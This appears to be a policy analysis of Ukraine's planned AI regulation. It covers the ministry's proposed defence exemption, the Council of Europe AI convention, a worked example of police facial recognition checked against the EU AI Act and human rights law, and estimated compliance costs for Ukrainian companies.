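The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine plans to leave AI in the defence sector unregulated. In the White Paper, it argues that restrictions in national law would put the country at a disadvantage against Russia, which would not restrict itself. The ministry instead wants an international convention on military AI, with a mechanism to check compliance.

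That is a reasonable position for a country under attack, but "the defence sector" is a loose term. The AI Act excludes systems in so far as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. This exclusion is wider than the ministry's wording because it also covers a security service's counter-intelligence work, but narrower because it doesn't exempt payroll or recruitment software just because an army runs it. A Ukrainian law that exempted the whole sector would exempt more than the EU allows.

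The Council of Europe's AI convention, which Ukraine signed in May 2025, fills some of the gap. CEDEM's *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use* (2025) treats it as a guideline for Ukraine. The convention mainly covers AI used by public authorities or by private companies on their behalf. It requires states to assess risks to human rights, provide effective remedies and set up independent oversight. Once Ukraine ratifies the convention, these obligations will bind the state whether or not it has joined the EU.

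The convention excludes national defence entirely. States may also leave out activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international human rights law, a condition the AI Act lacks. However, the convention is written in general terms and doesn't specify when police may switch on a camera.

### An example: facial recognition under martial law

Kyiv already has cameras that can compare passing faces with a police database of offenders. In the metro, a camera takes 10 to 30 shots a second and sends the best five to a data centre, which keeps the information for a month, according to CEDEM's *Cameras with facial recognition on city streets. Is it legal?* A city company administers the system, and the Interior Ministry and the Security Service develop the algorithms. In a paper on facial recognition under martial law, Dmytro Ovsianiuk, an analyst at the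 police academy, and Dmytro Khudenko, a police veteran, write that criminal analysis units have long used the technology successfully. After the full-scale invasion, Ukraine also began to use Clearview AI, an American face search engine that relies on pictures scraped from the internet.

DSLU has followed this kind of technology since at least April 2020, when it published an article on whether the state's quarantine app, Diia Vdoma, threatened digital rights. During the war it worked on facial recognition with CEDEM and ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. After a discussion with the three organisations, Ukrainian officials asked DSLU and CEDEM to draft recommendations and to assess the human rights impact of some of the state's AI applications. The request is encouraging, but nothing obliged officials to make it or to act on the recommendations or assessments.

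Tetiana Avdieieva of DSLU has been blunter in public. *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* quotes her as saying she did not want the authorities to be known as "the guys who use very intrusive and abusive services". She fears that someone could later use such tools against activists. But CEDEM's *Case Study Ukraine* (2023) found that biometric and counter-terrorism technologies did not yet seem to have severe effects on activists or journalists, though it identified technical and legal pitfalls.

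Suppose a man steals a laptop from a shop in Kyiv. The police get an image of his face from the shop's camera. They want to search recorded metro footage for him, then add the image to the watchlist for the live cameras.

General rules on policing, criminal procedure and personal data apply to facial recognition. Liudva (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technologies and Ukraine*, found that Ukrainian law had no specific rules for the technology and too few safeguards for the data. This gap is serious because, as Kariev points out in a 2024 article on the legal status of facial recognition devices, a person can change a stolen password but not a face. Martial law permits further limits on privacy, though Mysyshyn notes that international law allows only limited departures from human rights in an emergency.

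The European Convention on Human Rights also applies. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after Moscow police used facial recognition to track down a man who had protested alone and peacefully in the metro. A laptop thief has a weaker case than a peaceful protester, but the judgment also requires detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, which protect both equally.

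The AI Act would treat the police's options differently:

| What the authorities do | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Search for the thief on live cameras | Prohibited, because ordinary theft is not on the list of serious crimes that can justify it |
| Search recorded footage for him | Allowed as a high-risk use, but police may not take action against him on the match alone |
| Look him up in a scraped database | The Act bans building such a database by indiscriminate scraping, but is less clear about searching one that already exists |
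| Use the cameras to find a Russian agent | Outside the Act, if the Security Service does it purely for national security |

If the man had committed an armed robbery, police could use the live cameras to look for him, but only if national law allowed such searches and a court or independent authority approved this one. Ukraine could choose not to allow these searches. For recorded footage, police normally need approval within 48 hours, but the Act waives this requirement for the first identification of a suspect from verifiable facts. The search for the laptop thief probably falls under that exception, but a country that wanted more protection could require approval in such cases too.

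The hunt for the agent falls outside the AI Act and, if it counts as defence, outside the law the ministry plans. Human rights law still applies to it. Because the police also use the camera system against ordinary crime, the system is not exempt, and its developers would have to meet the Act's requirements.

Searches for draft evaders are harder to classify. A police officer who scans a metro station for men avoiding mobilisation is enforcing the law, but for a military purpose. A broad defence exemption would let the authorities classify the search as defence and avoid all the safeguards. Ukraine's AI law should settle this explicitly, preferably by treating every police search as law enforcement.

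### What compliance would cost

Complying with all of the AI Act's requirements could cost businesses tens of millions of euros over three to five years. Stanislav Yukhymenko of the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting, a Ukrainian think tank, made this estimate in January 2026, according to European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026). He assumes that 10–15% of Ukrainian AI companies will develop high-risk AI. For the rest, he expects the burden to be mostly organisational and legal, "less about money and more about discipline and time".

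Ukraine has more than 240 AI companies, so his assumption means roughly 24 to 36 high-risk developers. If they bore the whole cost, even €20 million would come to more than €550,000 each, which is a lot for a startup. The cost looks manageable for the industry as a whole, since €50 million over five years would be about 3% a year of a market worth nearly $420 million.

The estimate is rough and depends heavily on the 10–15% figure. It covers only businesses' costs, and the state would also have to pay for the regulator. It also includes costs that exporters would face even without a Ukrainian law, because they have to comply with the Act anyway. Nobody appears to have separately counted the costs for companies that sell only in Ukraine.
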